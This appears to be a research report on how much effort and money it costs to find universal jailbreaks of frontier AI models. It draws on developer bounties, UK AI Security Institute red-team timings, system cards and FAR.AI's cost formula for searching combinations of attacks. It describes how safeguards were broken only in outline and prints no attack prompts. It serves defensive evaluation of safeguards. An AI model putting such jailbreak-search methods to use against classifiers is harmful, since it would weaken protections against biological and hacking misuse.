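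Experts could break the two-stage system, even though its record of zero universal jailbreaks was statistically stronger than the production system's. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers. At that rate, the two-stage system's 569,000 queries would have produced none only about 4% of the time, while the production system's 198,000 would have produced none 32% of the time. This suggests that a bounty measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the kind of people who join it, using the tools they have.

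Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the two government institutes found universal jailbreaks in versions of the classifiers, in one case by using an automated system to improve a less effective attack. The testers had access that no ordinary attacker would get, including to unguarded versions of the models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. Because of this access, their results give only a rough idea of what an outsider would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

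### The bounties from May 2025 onwards

Anthropic opened a second invitation-only bounty in May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). HackerOne again ran the programme, which accepted both participants from the 2024 bounty and new applicants and closed on 18 May. The classifiers in this bounty were probably the separate classifiers in the later comparison, or closely related to them, since they guarded the same model.

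Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a slightly different scale, from $1,500 to $26,000. The top figure assumes that a skilled tester needs about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak, which pays $520 an hour. Fifty hours was also the average time for the four participants who passed all eight levels of the February challenge, each of whom needed at least an estimated 33. The universal jailbreaks on the separate classifiers then took 27 hours on average, about half what Anthropic had assumed. A tester who earned the full $25,000 for 27 hours' work would have made more than $900 an hour.

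Anthropic did not publish how many jailbreaks the May bounty found. Its safeguards document says only that the bounty and other testing had revealed "several jailbreaking methods", that most of them badly degraded the model's answers, and that Anthropic had effective fixes for them all. Before launch, the company had also replayed successful attacks from an earlier bounty. The system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing blocked 93.1% of them, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. The candidate missed about a quarter as many old attacks, but people still found new ones. Anthropic had warned that they might, because the classifiers it deployed were smaller than the ones in its earlier tests and had to raise fewer false alarms.

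On 22 May the bounty became a permanent programme for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The model's ordinary protections handled other CBRN requests, so any cost measured in this programme applies only to biological weapons.

By February 2026 the top reward had reached $45,000, three times the 2024 figure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* from that month describes a programme in which approved testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, get free access and try to obtain informative answers to eight harmful biology questions. Partial success also earns a reward, on a scale that favours universal jailbreaks. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 testers had been active each month. At the earlier rate of $520 an hour, $45,000 would pay for about 87 hours, but Anthropic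 does not say that it raised the reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find. It may have wanted to attract more testers or outbid other buyers.

Anthropic has published few results for a programme of this size. It reports that bounty participants and outside testers found jailbreaks, and that by February 2026 it had fixed all but the most recent. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found, how many hours they spent or how much it paid out in total. It knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025, and its contractors had found none for sale or in private circulation. Anthropic acknowledges that the contractors may not have gained access to the places where people trade jailbreaks.

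Fixing the privately discovered jailbreaks took longer than Anthropic had hoped. In May 2025 it had written that training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, and that it could often complete a simple fix within ten days. Slower fixes reduce the work an attacker has to do. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and works for a week, an attacker who needs ten weeks of help has to find about ten, which takes about 1,000 hours. If each jailbreak works for five weeks, the attacker needs only two, which take 200 hours.

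Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers had not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. They needed no jailbreak to get past the classifiers, although the model's own training may still have led it to refuse harmful requests.

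## Expert hours measured by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute times its own specialists, whereas Anthropic's bounties depended on whoever chose to take part. By late 2025, these specialists had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they had attacked. The Institute's best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. This is good evidence that some systems became much more time-consuming to attack. But the 40-fold ratio comes from a single pair of unnamed systems, and it doesn't show how much of the increase came from classifiers.

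### How the institute tests safeguards

The institute tests safeguards by agreement with the developers. Its experts pose as attackers, try to get answers that break the developer's rules, and report what worked so the developer can fix the weakness. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, named two of these partnerships in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), one with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and one with Anthropic on its Constitutional Classifiers.

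The institute timed the experts until they had a strong universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets forbidden information with roughly the accuracy of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This looks like a higher bar than the one in Anthropic's bounties, which accepted answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The experts always succeeded, so their times measure how long it took to find a jailbreak, rather than only setting a lower bound. The hours are still those of the finders, who attack AI models for a living. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

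The testers may also have had help that an ordinary attacker would lack. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections and enforcement so that they could probe one component at a time, which could spare them from having to replace banned accounts. The institute doesn't say how much of this help the testers had in its published comparisons, but it says it sometimes tests models before release or with safeguards that differ from the public version's.

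Staff pay gives a rough idea of what the hours cost. Staff below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, about $195,000, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the top salary and 1,700 working hours a year, an hour costs about $115, 10 minutes about $19 and seven hours about $800. Many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. At $2 million a year, seven hours would cost about $8,200.

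Neither estimate includes tools or query charges. The newspaper's reporters watched four of the experts use custom software to send thousands of queries to a chatbot, which eventually answered a biological-weapons request. At two cents a query, 5,000 queries would cost only $100, but writing the software may have taken far longer than running it.

### Two systems released six months apart

Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers guard most heavily. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public weakness, and the model then complied with 98% of harmful requests. On the later system, an expert spent more than seven hours developing a new and more complex attack, after which the model complied with 89%. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, which the UK AI Security Institute rounds to 40.

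The institute describes the two attacks as performing similarly. The gap between 98% and 89% compliance matters less if the attacker can retry. If a project needs 50 answers and the attacker asks for each one once, the chance of getting all 50 is 0.98^50, or 36%, with the first attack and 0.89^50, or 0.3%, with the second. But refusals are easy to notice, and if the attacker retries each refused request once, with an independent chance of success, the chances rise to 98% and 54%. The institute also warns that compliance is an imperfect guide to risk, because it doesn't measure whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

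The main problem with the 40-fold figure is that the two times measure different kinds of work. Someone else had already discovered and published the weakness in the earlier system, so the 10 minutes cover only finding and applying it, while the seven hours include the discovery. If the earlier developer had fixed the public weakness before the test, and the expert had then needed two hours to find a new one, the ratio would have been about 3.5, and that single fix would account for the rest of the 40-fold rise.

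The published ratio is still the relevant one for an attacker at the time, because a working public jailbreak makes a system easy to attack even if new jailbreaks would be hard to find.

The ratio also rests on one search per system. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate on each system, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of average times, given a single pair with a ratio of 42, runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The institute presents the pair as an example and does not say how it chose it. If the pair were the fastest and slowest searches among ten equally hard systems, there would be an almost 50% chance of a ratio of at least 42. Luck is a less convincing explanation than those figures suggest, because a public attack was enough for one system and the other required a new attack.

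The testers' methods also changed between tests. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, the team had come up with more sophisticated attacks. If better methods had made the testers three times as fast by the second test, that test would have taken 21 hours with the earlier methods, and the safeguards would have improved by more than the recorded times show. The 40-fold figure describes the increase in time for an attacker who keeps up with the field, and would understate it for one who doesn't.

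The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), describes the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". That wording suggests an older and a newer model from the same company, but the UK AI Security Institute does not name the models or their developers. The institute's own summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, makes a narrower claim, that the time needed is rising only for certain models and types of request.

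### Differences between developers, subjects and types of access

Three other comparisons show how much the expert time required depends on the target. The table combines times from the UK AI Security Institute with times Davies gave in the talk.

| What differs | Easier case | Harder case | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date (biological misuse) | Earlier system: 10 minutes | System released six months later: more than 7 hours | 40 |
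| Developer (biological misuse) | One recent model: 30 minutes | Another recent model: 5 hours | 10 |
| Type of request (same model) | Other harmful requests: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours | 30 |
| Access to the model's weights | Open: 20 minutes | Closed: 5 hours | 15 |

The five-hour times may all come from one well-defended system. If so, the last three rows contain four separate measurements instead of six, and an unusually slow or fast search on that system would distort all three ratios.

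The 40-fold difference between the two models released six months apart may partly reflect differences between developers. Two recent models differed tenfold on biological misuse without a long gap between their releases. If the models in the 40-fold pair came from different companies, and the second company was already ten times better at guarding its models, only about a fourfold rise would be attributable to the six months. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into building and testing defences, and to which systems they choose to give the strongest defences. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks.

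A model can look strong or weak depending on the type of request. Davies pointed out that a model may appear very robust in its developer's release report, and within days social media posts may show it giving toxic answers. Both the report and the posts can be accurate, because the extra protection may cover only a narrow set of biological requests. Protection varies even within a subject, and the institute found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

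Open-weight models are easy to attack because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusal training with little effort, and the developer can't repair a copy that it doesn't host. The 20 minutes needed to attack that model is therefore unlikely to change much.

### How much of the rise came from classifiers

The institute says progress followed several changes at once. Companies introduced new safety training, such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. They also added real-time monitoring, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and put more work into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. The institute published no test of the later system with its classifiers switched off, so the 40-fold difference between the earlier and later systems doesn't show how much each change contributed.

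Comparing types of request gives better evidence because the model and developer stay the same. Ordinary refusal training covers many kinds of harm, while the strongest extra layers often cover only biology. A 30-fold difference within one model suggests that protection aimed at a particular subject can greatly increase the time needed to jailbreak a model. Outside biology, jailbreaking this model took 10 minutes, the same as for the earlier system in the 40-fold pair.

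Even so, the 30-fold difference doesn't isolate the effect of classifiers. The developer may also have trained the model harder on biological requests, or fixed more of the jailbreaks reported in that field. Biology may also be easier to guard. The institute notes that when a type of harmful request has few innocent uses, a developer can block more of it without annoying ordinary users. Anthropic's replay of its 2024 bounty queries, which found a 28-fold rise in queries per successful answer, isolates the effect of classifiers better, but it measured single answers rather than new universal jailbreaks.

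The institute found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. More capable models tended to do slightly better, but a straight line based on capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies recalled that people once expected a smarter model to understand what an attacker was doing and refuse. The trend was far too weak to suggest that newer models' greater intelligence alone would produce a 40-fold rise.

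This result makes the rival explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The competition measured the average success rate of attacks across a wide range of malicious requests to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. It did not measure how long it takes to find a biological jailbreak. Greater capability can also weaken defenses if the main model becomes much more capable than the separate model that monitors it, because the monitor may then be unable to interpret some of the harmful exchanges it is supposed to catch.

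### What the times imply for other attackers

The institute expects that a novice would take "far longer" than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but it has published no timed test of novices. The gap would probably be much smaller for the earlier system, where the attacker only had to find and apply a weakness that someone else had published. If so, the time needed rose even more for novices than for experts, whose time rose by a factor of 40.

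An attacker who can choose between models can pick the one in the table that takes the least expert time to jailbreak. If both of the recent models in the developer comparison could help with a biological project, the attacker would need 30 minutes of expert work, however much the better-defended company had spent. Strong safeguards on one model protect the public only to the extent that it can do things less guarded models can't.

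That advantage is temporary. The institute estimated in 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a well-guarded closed model might be available in an open one within a year. Jailbreaking the open model might then take closer to 20 minutes than to five hours. The institute argues that the delay is still valuable because it gives governments and companies time to prepare. On this view, safeguards can be useful without holding indefinitely.

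The institute broke the safeguards of every system it tested, but it doesn't say how many of the more than 30 advanced systems it has studied were tested this way. If it tested ten, up to about 26% of comparable systems could still withstand its experts, at 95% confidence. If it tested 30, up to about 10% could. These estimates assume a random sample of systems, but the institute worked with companies that agreed to take part.

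### Timed tests in 2026

The clearest later figure comes from The New York Times, which reported in May 2026 that Davies and the red team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank CNAS, appears to describe the same test. It dates the work to April, identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and calls the result a universal jailbreak.

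Six hours is close to the longest time in the 2025 results, which was for biology. For other harmful requests, jailbreaking the well-guarded model in the 2025 comparison took only 10 minutes. The new figure may therefore mean that at least one developer had extended strong protection to hacking. The institute didn't name the 2025 model or say whether the other requests included hacking, so the difference can't be read as a 36-fold rise.

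CNAS, by contrast, argues that an automated attack the institute published in February 2026 opened an era of easier jailbreaks. It cites the GPT-5.5 result and the institute's test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, where a first jailbreak took hours and extending it to longer tasks took days. These times don't establish the claim, because nobody has published how long the same models would have taken to break without the new method, and six hours is only slightly less than the seven or more recorded in 2025. The hours would also have stayed roughly level if attacks and safeguards had improved at about the same rate.

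The government said in December 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute's trends report would become a regular publication, but by late October 2026 the institute's *Updates on AISI's work* listed no second edition. Most of the red team posts that the institute lists from after February 2026 are about AI agents that misbehave and the systems that monitor them. The institute may have timed more attacks than it has published, since The New York Times reports that it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

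## Bounties and outside testing reported for models released since mid-2025

Developers publish some results of outside testing when they release a model, usually in a safety report called a system card. OpenAI reported in summer 2025 that specialists at the UK AI Security Institute had found seven universal jailbreaks against early safeguards for ChatGPT agent and one against those for GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours any of the eight took, so its reports are better evidence that the jailbreaks existed than of how much work they took. Other testers spent about 500 recorded hours on the two products and found no universal jailbreak that passed every layer of safeguards and still gave good answers. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak.

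### OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution added the safeguards meant for a model that could. OpenAI trained the model to refuse and added two classifiers. A fast one picks out conversations about biology, and a slower one, which reasons before it decides, checks those conversations for dangerous help and can block an answer. GPT-5 used the same two classifiers.

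| Product | Testers | Effort | Finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety | 179 submissions, hours not given | 16 submissions above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | 40 hours | 3 partial weaknesses |
| ChatGPT agent, early versions | UK AI Security Institute | 4 rounds, hours not given | 7 universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-5 | 19 people with doctorates in biology | About 380 hours | 46 potential jailbreaks, 3 with practically useful content |
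| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | 80 hours | Partial weaknesses, and a possible full bypass with much poorer answers |
| GPT-5 | Participants on Gray Swan's platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports |
| GPT-5 | UK AI Security Institute | Hours not given | Several jailbreaks of the model itself, one of which passed every layer |

The 19 biologists worked on GPT-5 for ten days and shared their discoveries in a chat channel. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI calculates that they spent an average of about 8.2 hours on each of their 46 reports of suspected jailbreaks. Only three reports contained information that OpenAI considered useful for developing a weapon, or one per 127 hours, and OpenAI says its classifier would have blocked all three. If so, the group found no complete jailbreak in 380 hours. The zero-finds bound then gives an average of at least 127 hours per complete jailbreak, which happens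 to be the same figure. OpenAI appears to have judged the three reports afterwards, whereas an attacker who saw the block could have tried something else.

FAR.AI's 40 and 80 hours give much lower minimums, about 13 and 27 hours per find. Even these are hard to reconcile with the roughly seven hours the UK institute needed on the harder system in its 40-fold comparison. A team that averaged one universal jailbreak every seven hours would go 80 hours without one only about once in 90,000 tries. FAR.AI's team must have been slower, had less help from the developer or faced a harder system. FAR.AI concluded that ChatGPT agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on one component, monitoring of the model's reasoning and tool use.

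Gray Swan's participants needed about 102 attempts per high-quality report. The system blocked them once every four messages on average, so if each attempt was a single message, each report came with about 26 blocks. OpenAI then checked 60 of the successful examples, ten from each of six groups of similar attacks. Its classifier would have stopped 58, and the other two were grading errors. If those 58 were a random sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, or about 14 of the 277 reports.

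OpenAI's own measurements give a rough idea of how much the classifiers add. On a set of difficult prompts from expert testers, ChatGPT agent's training alone failed 12.1% of the time. The fast classifier catches 96% of biology conversations, and the slower one catches 83.8% of dangerous content in a hard test set. If the layers fail independently, the share of prompts that get a dangerous answer falls to

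0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 2.4%

The expected number of attempts per answer then rises from about 8 to 42, roughly fivefold. Anthropic's replay of its 2024 bounty queries showed a 28-fold rise. The fivefold figure is probably too low, because OpenAI's hard set includes jailbreaks that an earlier version of the classifier missed. The Gray Swan check points to a factor of at least 20. Neither calculation covers an attacker who adapts to the classifiers, and both concern single answers.

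### What OpenAI fixed before release

The UK institute first tested an early version of the safeguards on o3, an older OpenAI model. The seven universal jailbreaks it found later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent too. OpenAI reports that it fixed all seven and would send the institute the updated system for more testing. The launch report therefore contains no results from the institute on the repaired safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on the launch, concludes that even after the fixes, it is unclear how hard new vulnerabilities are to find.

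For each of the 16 high-scoring submissions from the biosafety experts, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. It does not say how many fell into each group.

OpenAI released GPT-5 while it was still fixing the jailbreak that passed every layer of safeguards. OpenAI argues that an ordinary attacker would have triggered many flags while developing the jailbreak and would eventually have lost their account.

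A small test during the ChatGPT agent campaign supports that argument. OpenAI sent two days of testers' traffic through its enforcement process, which queued every tester active on those days for human review, and staff banned the accounts. How much this adds to an attacker's costs depends on how hard it is to get another account. If each account lasted for two eight-hour days, a 100-hour search would use about six. At the $30 each assumed in the opening worked example, they would cost less than $200. Bans are expensive for attackers only if the developer can recognise them when they return, which OpenAI says it tries to do.

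OpenAI also tested novices, though not on finding jailbreaks. Participants without a background in biology took 60-minute quizzes about producing two biological agents, one quiz without any AI model and one with ChatGPT agent. The average score for the first biological agent was 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it. For the second, the scores were 37.8% and 36.9%. These results make a large benefit from the model unlikely, but OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large one. An hour is also much less time than a determined novice could spend on a jailbreak.

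### The joint-testing statements of September 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the British and American institutes on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that the biology testing began in May and that the UK institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned product configurations that let harmful material in or out without flagging it. Testing the classifiers alone would have missed these faults. Anthropic's first bounty likewise excluded a jailbreak that relied on a deployment error.

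OpenAI said that by the end of this work, finding a universal jailbreak of the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. That suggests it had become harder, but neither organisation reported the number of flags or hours.

OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards. CyberScoop quotes the GPT-5 system card as reporting more than 9,000 hours by over 400 outside testers, but that total also covers subjects such as planning violent attacks. Dividing either total by the number of universal jailbreaks would not show how long each took to find, because OpenAI does not say which hours produced them.

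The American institute's best-documented result was an attack on users of ChatGPT agent, so it should not count as a universal jailbreak. The institute found two security flaws in the product and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computers a user's agent was working on. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

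Anthropic responded to one of the government testers' universal jailbreaks by restructuring its safeguards instead of blocking that single attack. This can make a whole family of attacks harder, including close variants that a narrow fix might miss. Anthropic did not report how many hours any of the testers' discoveries took.

### OpenAI's bounties for biology jailbreaks

OpenAI has offered a series of rewards to outsiders who find a universal jailbreak for biology. The later programs followed the format of *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). Entrants applied or were invited, and OpenAI looked for experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt, starting from a new conversation, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts.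 Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement.

| Announced | Product | Questions | Top reward | Testing period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | From 29 July 2025 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | From 16 September 2025 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex Desktop application | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Until 27 July 2026 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onwards | Not stated | $50,000 | Ongoing |

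OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) added a condition that the prompt must work "without prompting moderation", which makes the task harder and closer to real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the condition but cut the number of questions from ten to five. Having fewer questions makes a working prompt easier to find if the questions are equally hard, but the new ones may have been harder.

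When OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, it doubled the reward to $50,000 but did not say whether anyone had won it. At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, that pays for 400 hours of work by someone certain to succeed, or 40 hours by someone with a one-in-ten chance. It is slightly more than the $45,000 Anthropic was offering in February 2026. Neither company explains why it raised its reward.

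The secrecy also prevents outsiders from using the rewards as Schechter proposed, because they cannot tell whether anyone has claimed one.

OpenAI runs separate bounties for ordinary software flaws. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company raised the top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 in November 2026. That is more than three times the biology reward, but the gap is weak evidence that software flaws are harder to find, because they can also expose customers' data or the company's own systems.

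### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5

Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Fable 5 adds classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and sends most blocked requests to a weaker model. Anthropic said at launch that an outside bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing" (quoted in ITPro). The bounty presumably covered hacking, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports it in the chapter on hacking. The zero-finds bound gives an average of at least about 330 hours per universal jailbreak.

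Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also said the American government, the UK institute and other organisations had tested the models for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That seems to conflict with CNAS's description of the UK test of Fable 5, in which the institute found a first jailbreak in hours. The accounts can both be right if that jailbreak covered too few tasks to count as universal, or if the institute found it after Anthropic made its statement.

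The system card also reports how often Fable 5's hacking classifiers miss attacks when nobody is trying to evade them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, missing 0.7%. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so a user might have got some help before the block. Anthropic concludes that breaking the hacking safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

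Three days after the launch, the American government imposed export controls on both models because of a jailbreak that was not universal. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic suspended access for all users and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, since less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had asked to review the report, called the behaviour "the model working as intended" in an Atlantic article that Willison quotes.

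Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. It did not report how many hours Amazon's work took. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 as of 30 June. A much narrower jailbreak was still enough to take the model offline for more than two weeks, so the cost of finding a universal one can be the wrong measure for a government or company to watch.

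Afterwards, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of hacking jailbreaks. Two of its four measures concern an attacker's effort. One rates how much effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack once someone has it. The other rates how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak, and gives the lowest score to one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A jailbreak found in ten minutes and reported confidentially could get the same score on this measure as one that took months. That may be sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but the score would not show how much work it took to find the jailbreak.

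OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes targeted red-teaming on hacking and biology before the model's April release. In an outside test, the UK institute broke the hacking safeguards in about six hours. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 covers only biology, so its results cannot be combined with the institute's.

Outside testing before launch has also become less consistent. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the UK institute's pre-release testing in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute can still find weaknesses after release, but it cannot help Anthropic fix them beforehand.

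### What the release reports leave out

The most important missing number is the time the UK institute spent on OpenAI's systems, including failed attempts. Its seven jailbreaks of the early safeguards might have taken an average of ten hours each, or a hundred. OpenAI and the institute met about once a week, so they could probably have recorded the hours for each round and shown how the time per jailbreak changed as OpenAI made repairs.

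Total hours also hide differences in skill. The biologists who attacked GPT-5 could recognise a dangerous answer but were not necessarily good at getting one. About half had substantial experience of attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI chose the rest for their knowledge of computational biology. If only the experienced half had a real chance of finding a complete jailbreak, only about 190 of the 380 hours are useful evidence, and the minimum average time to find one falls from 127 hours to about 63. The institute's jailbreak specialists did find a complete jailbreak.

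They also had inside access to OpenAI's safeguards and did not risk account bans. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time this saved. If it made the search five times as fast, a jailbreak that took the institute 10 hours would take equally skilled outsiders 50 hours. A developer could measure the difference by giving two similar teams different levels of access.

### An unconfirmed jailbreak for every leading model

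In July 2026 the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have an unpublished universal jailbreak for all leading models. No developer or independent tester appears to have confirmed the claim, and the cost of finding the jailbreak is unknown. It is unclear what standard the jailbreak would meet, since an attack that produces some forbidden content from every model may fail on the biology questions in OpenAI's bounty.

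By contrast, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the same month, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran. Those tests give little evidence of whether the models would withstand a private method that FAR.AI had never seen.

If the claim is true, the bounties may be a poor way to uncover the jailbreak. Pliny turned down Anthropic's February 2025 prize because the data would stay unpublished, and OpenAI's $50,000 programme requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Someone who cares more about publishing than money could keep a working jailbreak for years without claiming the reward.

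## FAR.AI's dollar estimates for four frontier models

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on leading models from four companies and estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. The average was about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every combination, and FAR.AI puts the cost for them at more than $14,200. The two lower figures are good estimates of query charges for someone who already has FAR.AI's software. The $14,200 figure is much less reliable because FAR.AI gives the same figure for cases where its formula should give different ones.

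### How FAR.AI ran the test

FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand. Both sets covered the 23 main types of attack about evenly, so the red-teamer could not choose all 500 from the most promising type.

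The requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Each field had 72 requests. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and half were more general ones with an obvious harmful purpose.

Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. FAR.AI saved most of that by testing in three stages:

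1. Each combination faced eight requests per field, and stayed in the running for a field if it got at least four answered.
2. The survivors faced 24 different requests in that field and had to get at least 12 answered.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it got at least 54 answered, which is 75%.

The first stage is cheap and rejects few good attacks. A combination that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of getting at least four of eight requests answered, while one that works on 10% has only a 0.5% chance.

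A language model graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to help with the request, stay on topic and contain at least half of the harmful details in a rubric. FAR.AI mostly ran the models at high reasoning settings, which tend to make them harder to jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium setting in the first stage, which put them at a slight disadvantage, but they still passed.

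### How many jailbreaks the searches found

| Model | Random search (1,000 tried) | Expert choice (500 tried) | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These counts include any combination that reached the 75% threshold in at least one field. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the result by saying that $58 bought an attack that worked in every field tested. Random search found nothing that worked for biology on Grok 4.5, and most of the combinations it found worked in only one field.

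The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were also more likely than random ones to work in three or more fields. On Grok 4.5, three out of four entries on the expert's list worked in at least one field, so someone with the list would hardly need to search. FAR.AI gives dollar figures only for random search, and doesn't say how long the expert took to write the list.

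The expert did not seem to find new kinds of weakness. When the ten pairings of these two models with the five fields are ranked by average attack success rate, the order is almost the same for random and expert-chosen attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93).

FAR.AI also tested three slightly older models. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and none in their successors. Among the expert's combinations, ten were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, so it was better protected only for biology.

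### The cost formula

The average cost divides everything FAR.AI spent on a search by the number of jailbreaks it found. But an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes candidates in random order, tries each on a few requests, tests the promising ones thoroughly and stops at the first that passes:

cost = price per attempt × [K₁ + s(K − K₁)] × (candidates ÷ summed pass weights) × redundancy factor

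The price per attempt is the average query charge, which depends on the length of the text and the company's prices.

The term in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets K₁ = 8 screening attempts. A share s of candidates pass the screen, and each of those gets further attempts, for a total of K = 103.

The figure of 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. The attacker wants to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. The test should wrongly accept the weaker one at most 5% of the time and correctly accept the stronger one at least 80% of the time. The matching points on the normal curve are 1.645 and 0.842, which gives

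K = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

and rounding up gives 103. A finer distinction costs much more. To tell 80% from 75%, the attacker would need 441 attempts.

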